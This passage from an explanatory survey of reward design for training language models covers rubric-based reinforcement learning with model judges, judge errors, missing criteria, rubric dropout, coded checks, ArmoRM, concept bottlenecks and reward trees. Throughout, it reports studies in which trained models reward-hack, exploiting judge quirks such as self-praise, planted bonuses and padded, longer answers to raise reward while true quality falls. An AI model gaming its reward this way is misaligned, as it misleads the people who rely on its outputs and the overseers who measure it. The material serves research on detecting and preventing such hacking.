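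The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the model's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the share is 40%.

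| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the model's new medical credits were for things the panel thought it hadn't done. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise. The weak judge's reward rose throughout training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. HealthBench scores rose from 0.21 to a peak of 0.29, then fell to 0.28. With the strong judge, they reached 0.32 and stayed there.

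Some of the first 39% is probably noise. A judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit a few criteria at every check even if the model hasn't changed. The rate could also rise because real improvements run out, leaving only the noise. But noise would not have kept raising the weak judge's reward after the panel's had levelled off.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of these mistakes into three kinds. In 36%, the judge gave credit for meeting only some parts of a criterion, as with the bicarbonate calculation, even though its instructions required every part to be met. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, such as the gap between doses when the answer said "four times a day". In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.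 Splitting compound criteria into single ones should prevent some mistakes of the first kind, but the other two kinds come from how a judge interprets answers.

The panel is also an imperfect reference. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models with medical experts, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 for agreement. The weak training judge scored 76.3, but the strong one scored 80.2, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the criteria in the strong judge's runs. The experts also marked answers by older models to different questions, so the comparison shows that the panel is generally competent, but not that it was right about these answers.

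A panel of three large models is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric into the trained model's own instructions, had it write answers, and measured how probable it found each answer, per word fragment, with and without the rubric in view. In symbols,

gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it).

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The weak judge's reward did not show when to stop training in any of the runs.

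In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubric. Without the rubric, training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria, but it couldn't tell what they would be for a new question. Each rubric covers only one question, so the model has to guess the criteria for other questions from thousands of examples.

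Real judges have many quirks at once, so it is hard to tell which ones a model exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced quirks deliberately. A normal judge scored each answer on its rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had some irrelevant property: certain words, a blessing, a particular format or self-praise. They tested each of the four quirks on two datasets. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the quirk, and its total reward kept rising while the normal judge's score stalled or fell.

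On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a planted bonus of 0.5 for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Since the bonus was the only difference, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between judges. However, the bonus may well be larger and more consistent than a natural bias, so the result doesn't indicate how much damage to expect in practice.

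How soon the model exploited a quirk depended on whether the quirk was associated with good answers early in training. On the instruction-following dataset, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model was exploiting them by about step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model took until about step 478 to exploit it. A designer could easily miss a quirk like self-praise in a short trial run, and she wouldn't find it in the rubric either, because it is in effect an unwritten criterion added to the reward.

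### When the judge is right but the list is short

Even a better judge can't score answers on a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions with the strong judge. When the three panel models judged pairs of answers by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

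| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, probably because of what the rubrics rewarded. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

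Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for facts and one for containing no false claims. A short answer with four correct facts and no false claims scores 5 out of 10. A long answer with eight of the facts and one false claim scores 8, and further false claims don't lower its score. This happens even though every criterion is reasonable and the judge marks each one correctly. The problem is the same as with the city budget that left out the pipes, except that a designer can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

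The judges without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions named the five qualities in the table and added that a response that lists many items but gets several wrong should score below a shorter, accurate one. The description of the lower-scoring response comes close to describing the trained model. Many readers would agree with the instruction, but judges who hadn't received it might have preferred the original model less often. The experiment therefore compares a long list of specific criteria with a short list of general ones. The general list worked better as a check here, although a similar list had worked worse as a reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

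A patient who read the longer answers in full would see more false claims, mainly because those answers made more claims overall. Across training, answers that met more presence criteria made more claims in total (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01).

The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions. The trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, and the two ways of judging agreed on 58.5% of the questions with a clear winner instead of 27.8%. HealthBench's own rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid, so rubric-based judges had more reason to penalise a bad long answer.

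Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that all their references are language models, which may share blind spots with the judges. They also ran each training setup only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, and they suggest testing it by changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults. The results for judge error seem more secure than those for omission, because the two judges used identical rubrics and Wang and colleagues produced the same failure on purpose. No run has yet tested omission by comparing a rubric with and without the missing criteria.

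### Revising the rubric during training

The obvious fix for a missing criterion is to add it. The checklist researchers did this early on, when they noticed that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excess material and in a suitable tone. Other researchers have written penalties for known tricks, such as answers that praise themselves to impress the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite methods that keep revising the rubric during training, for instance by comparing pairs of the model's current answers to find missing criteria.

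Revising the list repairs coverage only for faults that a person or a model has noticed. Its advantage over writing a longer list at the start is that it can respond to mistakes the trained model has actually made. Gunjal and colleagues' trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not the rubrics included pitfall criteria. They suspect that a language model writing criteria in advance can't guess which mistakes the trained model will make. Even with revision, the designer has to catch mistakes before the model makes them routinely, because adding a criterion late can leave no good answers to reinforce, as in the scheduling experiment.

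Revising the criteria during training does not address how the judge applies each one. It also makes the reward harder to state. A reader can understand each version of the list, but the final policy was trained on all of them in turn, so no single version describes the full reward.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but, at each training step, ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria for a question and calculate the reward from the rest. This is meant to stop a model from reliably earning reward with a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to count as "well organised".

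When the method drops criteria at random, it must drop the same ones for every answer to a question. Suppose there are six criteria, and answer A meets the first three while answer B meets the first four. If the method scored A on criteria 1 to 3 and B on criteria 4 to 6, A would get 1 and B only 0.33, although B meets more of the full list. Random dropping also works poorly when criteria repeat each other. If three criteria test the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. A variant, block dropout, groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the repeated requirement is dropped half the time.

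Yang and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on different questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which costs about 20 times as much. The table shows the eight-billion-parameter model's best score from Claude and its average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
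| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The results for smaller models were similar but less regular, and the smallest gained nothing on medical questions when half the criteria were dropped.

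Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The science model without dropout scored 67.5 at its best, around step 200, about ten points above the late average of either dropout model, though the best of many checks slightly overstates performance. Knowing when to stop requires an expensive judge or a warning sign like the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. Dropout adds no cost, so a developer could use both.

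Randomly dropping criteria does not fill gaps in the list or correct the judge's misreadings. Yang and colleagues point out that every criterion is dropped equally often over many steps, so on average the reward favours the same answers as before. A false claim that no criterion mentions goes unpenalised whether the judge uses the full list or only part of it. Dropping does make the reward noisier, especially for answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion. Yang and colleagues think this is why the method works, but they present it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

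### Using code where code will do

The remaining response is to move as many decisions as possible from the judge to code. Language models are poor at questions such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, which a one-line program answers correctly. Code makes such a criterion fully understandable again, because anyone can read the program and apply it by hand. But code adds no coverage, and for less mechanical criteria it brings back the gaps of coded answer-checkers.

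*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* tests this. The checklist method had a language model write a program only when it was highly confident that code could check the requirement exactly. On FollowBench, the full method scored 75.3, compared with 73.8 without the programs and 73.6 without the judge, so the two worked best together. But on format requirements, the score was higher without the programs (68.7 against 64.0), although code ought to be strongest there. The programs helped most on content requirements, where they raised the score from 55.2 to 66.4.

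The programs mostly hurt performance when training started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Its FollowBench score was 51.7 with them and 55.3 without them, and its Arena-Hard score was 19.4 with them and 23.1 without them. Because the differences are so inconsistent, the safest reading is that programs written by a language model are not reliably better than the model's own judgement.

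One example suggests why. A user asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish, and one answer was a jumble of Spanish words, stray symbols and Chinese characters. The checklist asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate translation. The program that formed the coded part of the reward gave the jumble 100, and the model judge gave it 0. The program's criterion was more exactly defined than the judge's, but it tested for the wrong thing, and a designer would have had to read that program, among many thousands of others, to find out.

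## Designs that name some criteria and learn the rest

To understand a reward fully, a designer has to know who or what defined each term, set its weight and decides whether it applies to a particular answer. The table shows this for three rewards from earlier examples and five designs that leave at least one of these tasks to a learning algorithm.

| Design | Who defines the terms | Who sets their weights | Who decides whether a term applies |
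|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted criteria for chat answers | The designer | The designer, as an order of importance | A program the designer can read |
| Mug on a robot arm | The designer | An algorithm, from people's comparisons | A distance or angle measurement |
| Rubric | A person or a language model | Usually whoever writes the rubric | A language model acting as judge |
| ArmoRM | Whoever wrote the rating instructions for eight datasets | A small network, separately for each request | A network trained on the ratings |
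| Concept bottleneck | Researchers, as ten named concepts | A small network, separately for each request | A network trained on a language model's labels |
| Mixed features | Designers define four terms and a network learns a fifth | An algorithm, from one person's comparisons | Formulas for the four, the network for the fifth |
| Reward tree | Engineers choose the measurements and an algorithm chooses the cut-off points | An algorithm, from comparisons | A measurement and a cut-off point |
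| Criteria found in a trained model | The network, with names added afterwards | The network's training | The network |

Where a neural network decides whether a term applies, someone has to check that the term's name matches what the network measures.

### Scores for named qualities

Some datasets rate each answer on several qualities, such as honesty and safety. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a record of which answer did better overall, so a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept the ratings and trained a reward model, ArmoRM, to predict them.

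They started from an ordinary reward model with eight billion parameters, which turns a request and an answer into a long list of numbers. They froze this model and used linear regression to turn its numbers into 19 scores, one for each quality rated in the eight datasets. A second, much smaller network reads the request but not the answer, and gives each quality a weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight when a request could easily lead to a harmful answer, and a small one when a user needs help with a maths problem. The second network learned how to set the weights from comparisons of answers, using the Bradley-Terry rule, while the 19 scores stayed fixed.

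Most of the scores rose with the length of the answer. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity

They choose λ separately for each quality, so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for verbosity, answer B scores 0.7 and 0.3, and λ is 0.4. Subtracting λ times verbosity from correctness gives 0.44 for A and 0.58 for B, so B now ranks higher. However, the corrected score no longer measures only correctness, and it can fall when an answer gets longer for a good reason. The correlation is also zero only on the reference data, and a policy trained on this reward may write answers quite different from those in the dataset.

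RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of answers where one is known to be better. The table compares ArmoRM with the ordinary reward model it was built on.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Harder chat | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 97.3% |
| Older test sets | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Weighted average | 83.6% | 89.0% |

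ArmoRM came close to a reward model with 340 billion parameters (89.3%) and beat GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge (84.2%). This is good evidence that a reward with named terms can be accurate, but weaker evidence that the names helped, because ArmoRM also learned from more than half a million rated examples and about a million comparisons. The comparisons included 80,000 pairs from a dataset about steps in mathematical reasoning, which may explain much of its gain on reasoning. Separating the effect of the names from that of the data would require training an ordinary reward model on all the same data.

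The 19 names are also less informative than they sound. Four are overall verdicts on an answer, such as "overall score" and "overall quality". If the second network puts most of its weight on those, a reader learns only that the answer scored well because it was judged good overall. Helpfulness appears twice, once as judged by 200 American annotators and once as judged by GPT-4, because the two followed different instructions. Complexity is also on the list, and because no weight can be negative, the network can give it little or no weight but can't penalise it when a user wants a simple answer.

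*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for six concepts, including helpfulness, verbosity and confidence, inside ArmoRM and an ordinary reward model, Skywork. It compared each network's activity on contrasting answers to find a direction for each concept, then measured how closely that direction matched the one that raises the reward. A value of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.25 to 0.34 for Skywork, but only from −0.05 to 0.08 for ArmoRM.

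ArmoRM's reward therefore didn't follow any of the six concepts closely. A mixture of many scores need not resemble any one concept, so this doesn't show that the 19 scores are named wrongly. Nadaf also averaged the 19 scores' directions equally, which leaves out the weights that change with each request. In another test, ArmoRM on average scored more confident wording higher, although confidence isn't one of its 19 qualities. That test had only two pairs of answers, too few to establish a bias.

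### Forcing the reward through labelled concepts

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, object that ArmoRM repeats some of its terms and that its ratings are spread unevenly over the datasets. They chose ten concepts in advance, including correctness, honesty, safety and readability, and collected labels for all ten in the same way. Their reward is

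r = w·c

where c is the list of ten concept scores for an answer, and w is a list of weights that a second network chooses after reading the request. They call this a bottleneck because nothing about an answer can affect the reward except through the ten scores. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, these can be negative, so the model can count complexity or length against an answer.

GPT-4o produced the labels by comparing pairs of answers and rating which was better on each concept. The dataset contains about 64,000 requests, so labelling one pair per request on every concept would take about 640,000 judgements. This would be very expensive with human annotators, so Laguna and colleagues studied which labels to collect first.

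The method that worked best for choosing which labels to collect estimates how much the model would learn from each label. Choosing the labels the model is least sure about made no clear difference. Suppose several versions of the model fit the labels collected so far. For one pair of answers, every version gives a 50% chance that the first is more coherent, so a label wouldn't help to choose between the versions. For another pair, half the versions give 90% and half give 10%. The average is still 50%, but a label would be strong evidence against half the versions.

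The expected gain from a label, in bits, is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual versions. The average prediction has an uncertainty of 1 bit for both pairs. The individual versions average 1 bit for the first pair and 0.47 for the second, so the expected gain is 0 for the first label and 0.53 for the second. In an experiment with five runs per method, choosing which labels to collect by this rule improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than any of the alternatives.

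Preference predictions were about equally accurate whichever labels the researchers collected. Laguna and colleagues count this in the method's favour, because the concept scores improved without making the predictions less accurate. But it also means that a model can predict preferences equally well with worse concept scores, so good predictions are not evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

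Laguna and colleagues calculated the preferences in their experiment as a weighted sum of the ten concept labels, so nothing else could affect which answer was preferred. The experiment therefore can't show how many real preferences ten concepts would cover. It does show that a model can learn the ten concepts from fewer labels, which is useful only if they are the right concepts.

### When a score carries more than its name

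A concept score can also include information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose people prefer medical answers that contain a warning, but none of the ten concepts covers warnings. The model learns the concepts and the preferences at the same time, so it can improve its predictions by encoding the presence of a warning in another concept's score.

Suppose the readability labels record only which of two answers is easier to read. The model can then add 0.3 points to an answer's readability score for containing a warning. If only answer A contains a warning, a 0.5-point lead for A grows to 0.8, and a 0.5-point lead for B shrinks to 0.2. Both results still agree with the labels, so the readability score looks perfectly accurate even though it partly measures warnings.

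Leakage improves coverage, because the reward now responds to something the designer left off her list. But she can no longer trust each criterion's name to describe what it measures. If she raises the weight on readability, she also raises the reward for warnings, and a policy can increase its readability score by adding warnings to a page that readers can't follow.

ArmoRM prevents one kind of leakage by fixing its 19 scores before it learns the weights, so the comparisons used to learn the weights can't change what the scores measure. But the underlying reward model had already learned from people's preferences, and the ratings can contain leakage too. A rater who likes long answers may rate them higher for correctness, which could be one reason the scores rose with length.

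Laguna and colleagues worry about another kind of leakage, where a language model has seen the test data during its own training. They ran their main experiment with Llama 2, which came out before the dataset. When they used a version of Llama 3, which came out after it, the model's internal numbers already correlated strongly with the concepts, and extra labels gave little or no improvement. They suspect that Llama 3 had seen the data, but it is also a stronger model and might represent helpfulness or correctness well without having seen these examples.

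A designer can look for leakage by changing one property of an answer at a time. If adding a warning raises the readability score but readers find the answer no easier to follow, the score measures more than readability.

### Adding a term without a name

With leakage, an unnamed criterion hides inside a named one. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, instead gave the unnamed criterion a separate term. Their reward for a simulated car has four hand-coded features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. A small neural network supplies a fifth:

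r = w₁·lane + w₂·speed + w₃·heading + w₄·collision + w₅·network

They asked 15 licensed drivers to compare 100 pairs of driving paths each, then tested the rewards on each driver's answers to 75 new pairs. The fifth term improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four hand-coded features already predicted best. The best paths were almost the same for nearly everyone with only the hand-coded features, but varied somewhat between drivers when the fifth term was added.

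Katz and colleagues then plotted the network's output. For one driver, the output was highest when the car was driving straight ahead, and it fell near the other car and outside the lanes. So the network had learned a mixture of heading, collision avoidance and staying on the road, which the designers had already named.

This overlap makes the named weights harder to interpret. For some drivers, the network favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out. Suppose the heading term scores driving straight 0.5 points above turning right, while the network scores it 0.3 points below. Driving straight is then only 0.2 points ahead overall, so someone who read only the named terms would greatly overestimate how much the driver cared about going straight.

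The designers' choice of inputs also limited what the network could learn. At first, the network received the distance to the other car but not whether that car was in front or behind, so it scored being ahead of the other car the same as being behind it. When the researchers added an input for whether the cars were drawing apart or closing up, the network learned that the same driver preferred to be ahead. A learned term can cover a criterion that nobody named, but only if the network's inputs contain the information that criterion depends on.

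Adding a learned term can also spoil a reward that already works. Katz and colleagues report that the best paths stayed on the road and avoided collisions for every driver except the one whose accuracy had not improved. They chose each path from 10,000 candidates, and a more thorough search might have found other cases where the network's term was wrong.

A designer could limit the size of the unnamed term as a safeguard. The network's output lies between −1 and 1, so with a weight of 0.3 it can change the comparison between two moments by at most 0.6 points. If a full collision subtracts 1 point, the network can't offset that penalty at any single moment. But the reward adds up over the whole path, and over two moments the network could contribute 1.2 points, which is more than the penalty. The designer would therefore have to set the limit for the whole path, as with a small bonus that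 an agent can collect repeatedly.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, go further and name none of the terms. They fix only the form of the reward, a sum of non-negative learned factors, and use a prior that pushes most of them towards zero. This is meant to keep the model from relying on accidental patterns, such as length or style. They report less reward hacking and rewards that are easier to interpret than those of other methods. However, an answer can lose points only by having less of some factor, because no factor can subtract points for a fault. Someone also has to work out what each factor measures.

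### Learning rules that a person can read

Designers can also choose readable measurements and let an algorithm find the rules for combining them. A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a situation, such as whether the altitude is below 50. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, an end point with a fixed reward. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) and *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) develop the method for simulated fast jets. The researchers chose this setting because pilots recognise good flying but can't always explain what makes it good.

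The algorithm uses comparisons to give each whole flight a score. It divides that score equally among the flight's time steps, and sets each leaf's reward to the average score of the steps that fall in it. Suppose three flights have scores of −0.5, −1 and −3 per step, and a leaf contains four steps from the first, two from the second and three from the third. The leaf's reward is (−2 − 2 − 9)/9, or about −1.4.

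The algorithm builds the tree from a single leaf, repeatedly adding the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons. When no further question helps, or the tree reaches a size limit, it removes questions that contribute too little. The finished trees had about 20 leaves.

A tree can express some preferences that a weighted sum can't. No weight on height can make 20 cm the best height for carrying a mug, but a tree can split the range at 15 cm and 25 cm and score the heights in between highest. The designer has to measure height, but doesn't need to know in advance that people prefer a middle value.

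Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three tasks: flying in formation, chasing a jet that turned unpredictably, and landing. They measured the loss from using a learned reward in place of the true one, on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 is as bad as acting at random. The neural networks' loss was close to 0 on all three tasks, while the trees typically lost 0.12 in formation flying, 0.04 in the chase and 0.05 in landing. The true reward for formation flying was a simple weighted sum of three measurements, and a tree has to approximate such a smooth slope with steps. This may explain why the trees did worst there, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

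These comparisons came from a program with a known reward, not from pilots. The trees' performance did not drop much until about 20% of the program's answers were wrong. But Bewley, Lawry and Richards had worked with engineers to define 30 measurements, and the program's true reward used only measurements from that list. The algorithm had to find the relevant ones, but the experiment did not test what happens when a pilot cares about something that isn't on the list.

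In the chase, the true reward favoured a distance of 20 from the other jet and heavily penalised an altitude below 50. One of the trees learned the altitude limit, and agents trained with it broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But its lowest cut-off point for distance was 43.3, so it couldn't distinguish a distance of 5 from a distance of 40. A designer who reads the tree and notices this can collect more comparisons at close range.

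The designer can also trace a reward back to its evidence. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 time steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons between a flight that had visited this leaf and one that had visited its neighbour, the program chose the flight that had visited the neighbour every time. Another leaf had an unduly high reward because it contained a single moment from an otherwise excellent flight. A leaf's reward reflects the flights that passed through it, so a bad moment in a good flight can receive a high reward. A neural reward model can make similar mistakes, but with a tree the designer can find the exact flight that caused the problem.

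### Finding the criteria afterwards

Researchers can also train an ordinary reward model first and then look for the criteria it learned. The model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely matches anything a person would name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary.

This also splits the reward into parts, because a standard reward model's last step is a weighted sum. Nadaf gives the formula, which apart from a constant is

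r ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Here d₁ is a pattern, f₁ is how strongly it is active, and w·d₁ is how much each unit of strength adds to the reward. If a pattern for worked calculations has a strength of 3 and adds 0.4 per unit, it contributes 1.2 points. If a pattern for apologies has a strength of 2 and subtracts 0.3 per unit, it lowers the reward by 0.6 points.

The result looks like a hand-written list of criteria, but nobody chose or named the patterns. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to describe each pattern from the passages that activate it, because there are too many patterns for people to interpret by hand. One pattern associated with preferred answers activates on calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another on privacy, respect and responsible communication.

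A pattern can have a plausible description and still be a poor criterion. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent patterns for preferences on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Four relate directly to whether a statement is correct. Others include "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and a pattern for concluding or summarising statements. A pattern for disagreement might also help on this test, because the right answer often contradicts a common belief. In ordinary conversation, though, rewarding disagreement would favour contradicting users who are right.

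A language model can also read the comparisons and suggest criteria that would explain them. However researchers find the criteria, the most important test is how many choices the list can predict. They have to use new choices for this test, because a long list can overfit the original ones. Suppose an ordinary reward model predicts 75% of new choices and a judge using only the recovered criteria predicts 65%. Guessing would get 50%, so the list accounts for 15 of the 25 points that the reward model gains over guessing, or 60%. The other 40% would come from criteria that the list leaves out or describes badly.

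Predicting the choices wouldn't prove that the reward model uses the criteria as the list suggests. Nadaf studied a related problem by measuring 64 parts of each network in two ways. He first calculated how much each part directly added to the reward. He then replaced a part's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one, reran the rest of the network and measured how much the reward changed.

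The two rankings did not agree, with an average correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one example from Skywork, a part in the last layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing a part in the first layer changed the reward by about 30 points, because every later layer depends on it.

Nadaf ran this test on only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations could change a lot with more examples. The warning probably applies to the named patterns too. The formula gives a pattern's contribution to the reward, but a designer who wants to remove that pattern's influence needs to know how the reward changes without it.

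### Different rewards for different tasks

Developers can also use hand-written criteria for some tasks and learned rewards for others. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a language model released the same year, used hand-written rules to check whether an answer was accurate and in the right format. According to Wu, such rules are simple and usually make training more stable, but they work only for particular tasks. Trained reward models can be used for many tasks, but they need expensive preference data and are prone to overfitting and reward hacking.

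This suggests using code where an answer can be checked and a learned reward elsewhere. The two rewards don't have to use the same scale if training compares only answers to the same request, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. Suppose code gives four maths answers 1, 1, 0 and 0, while a learned model gives four essays 7.1, 6.9, 6.0 and 6.0. In each group, training reinforces the two answers above the average. The task with larger differences in reward can still have more influence on the model unless the developer adjusts for that.

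Someone still has to decide which reward each request gets. If a program sends a request for a proof to code that checks only final answers, the model can earn full reward with bad reasoning. ArmoRM avoids choosing a single reward for each request by adjusting the weights on its criteria, but a network rather than a person sets those weights.

Many requests also belong to both groups. An answer about paracetamol dosing needs the correct dose, which code can check, and a clear explanation, which code can't judge well. A developer who uses both rewards on the same answer has to decide how to weigh correctness against clarity, or give one priority.
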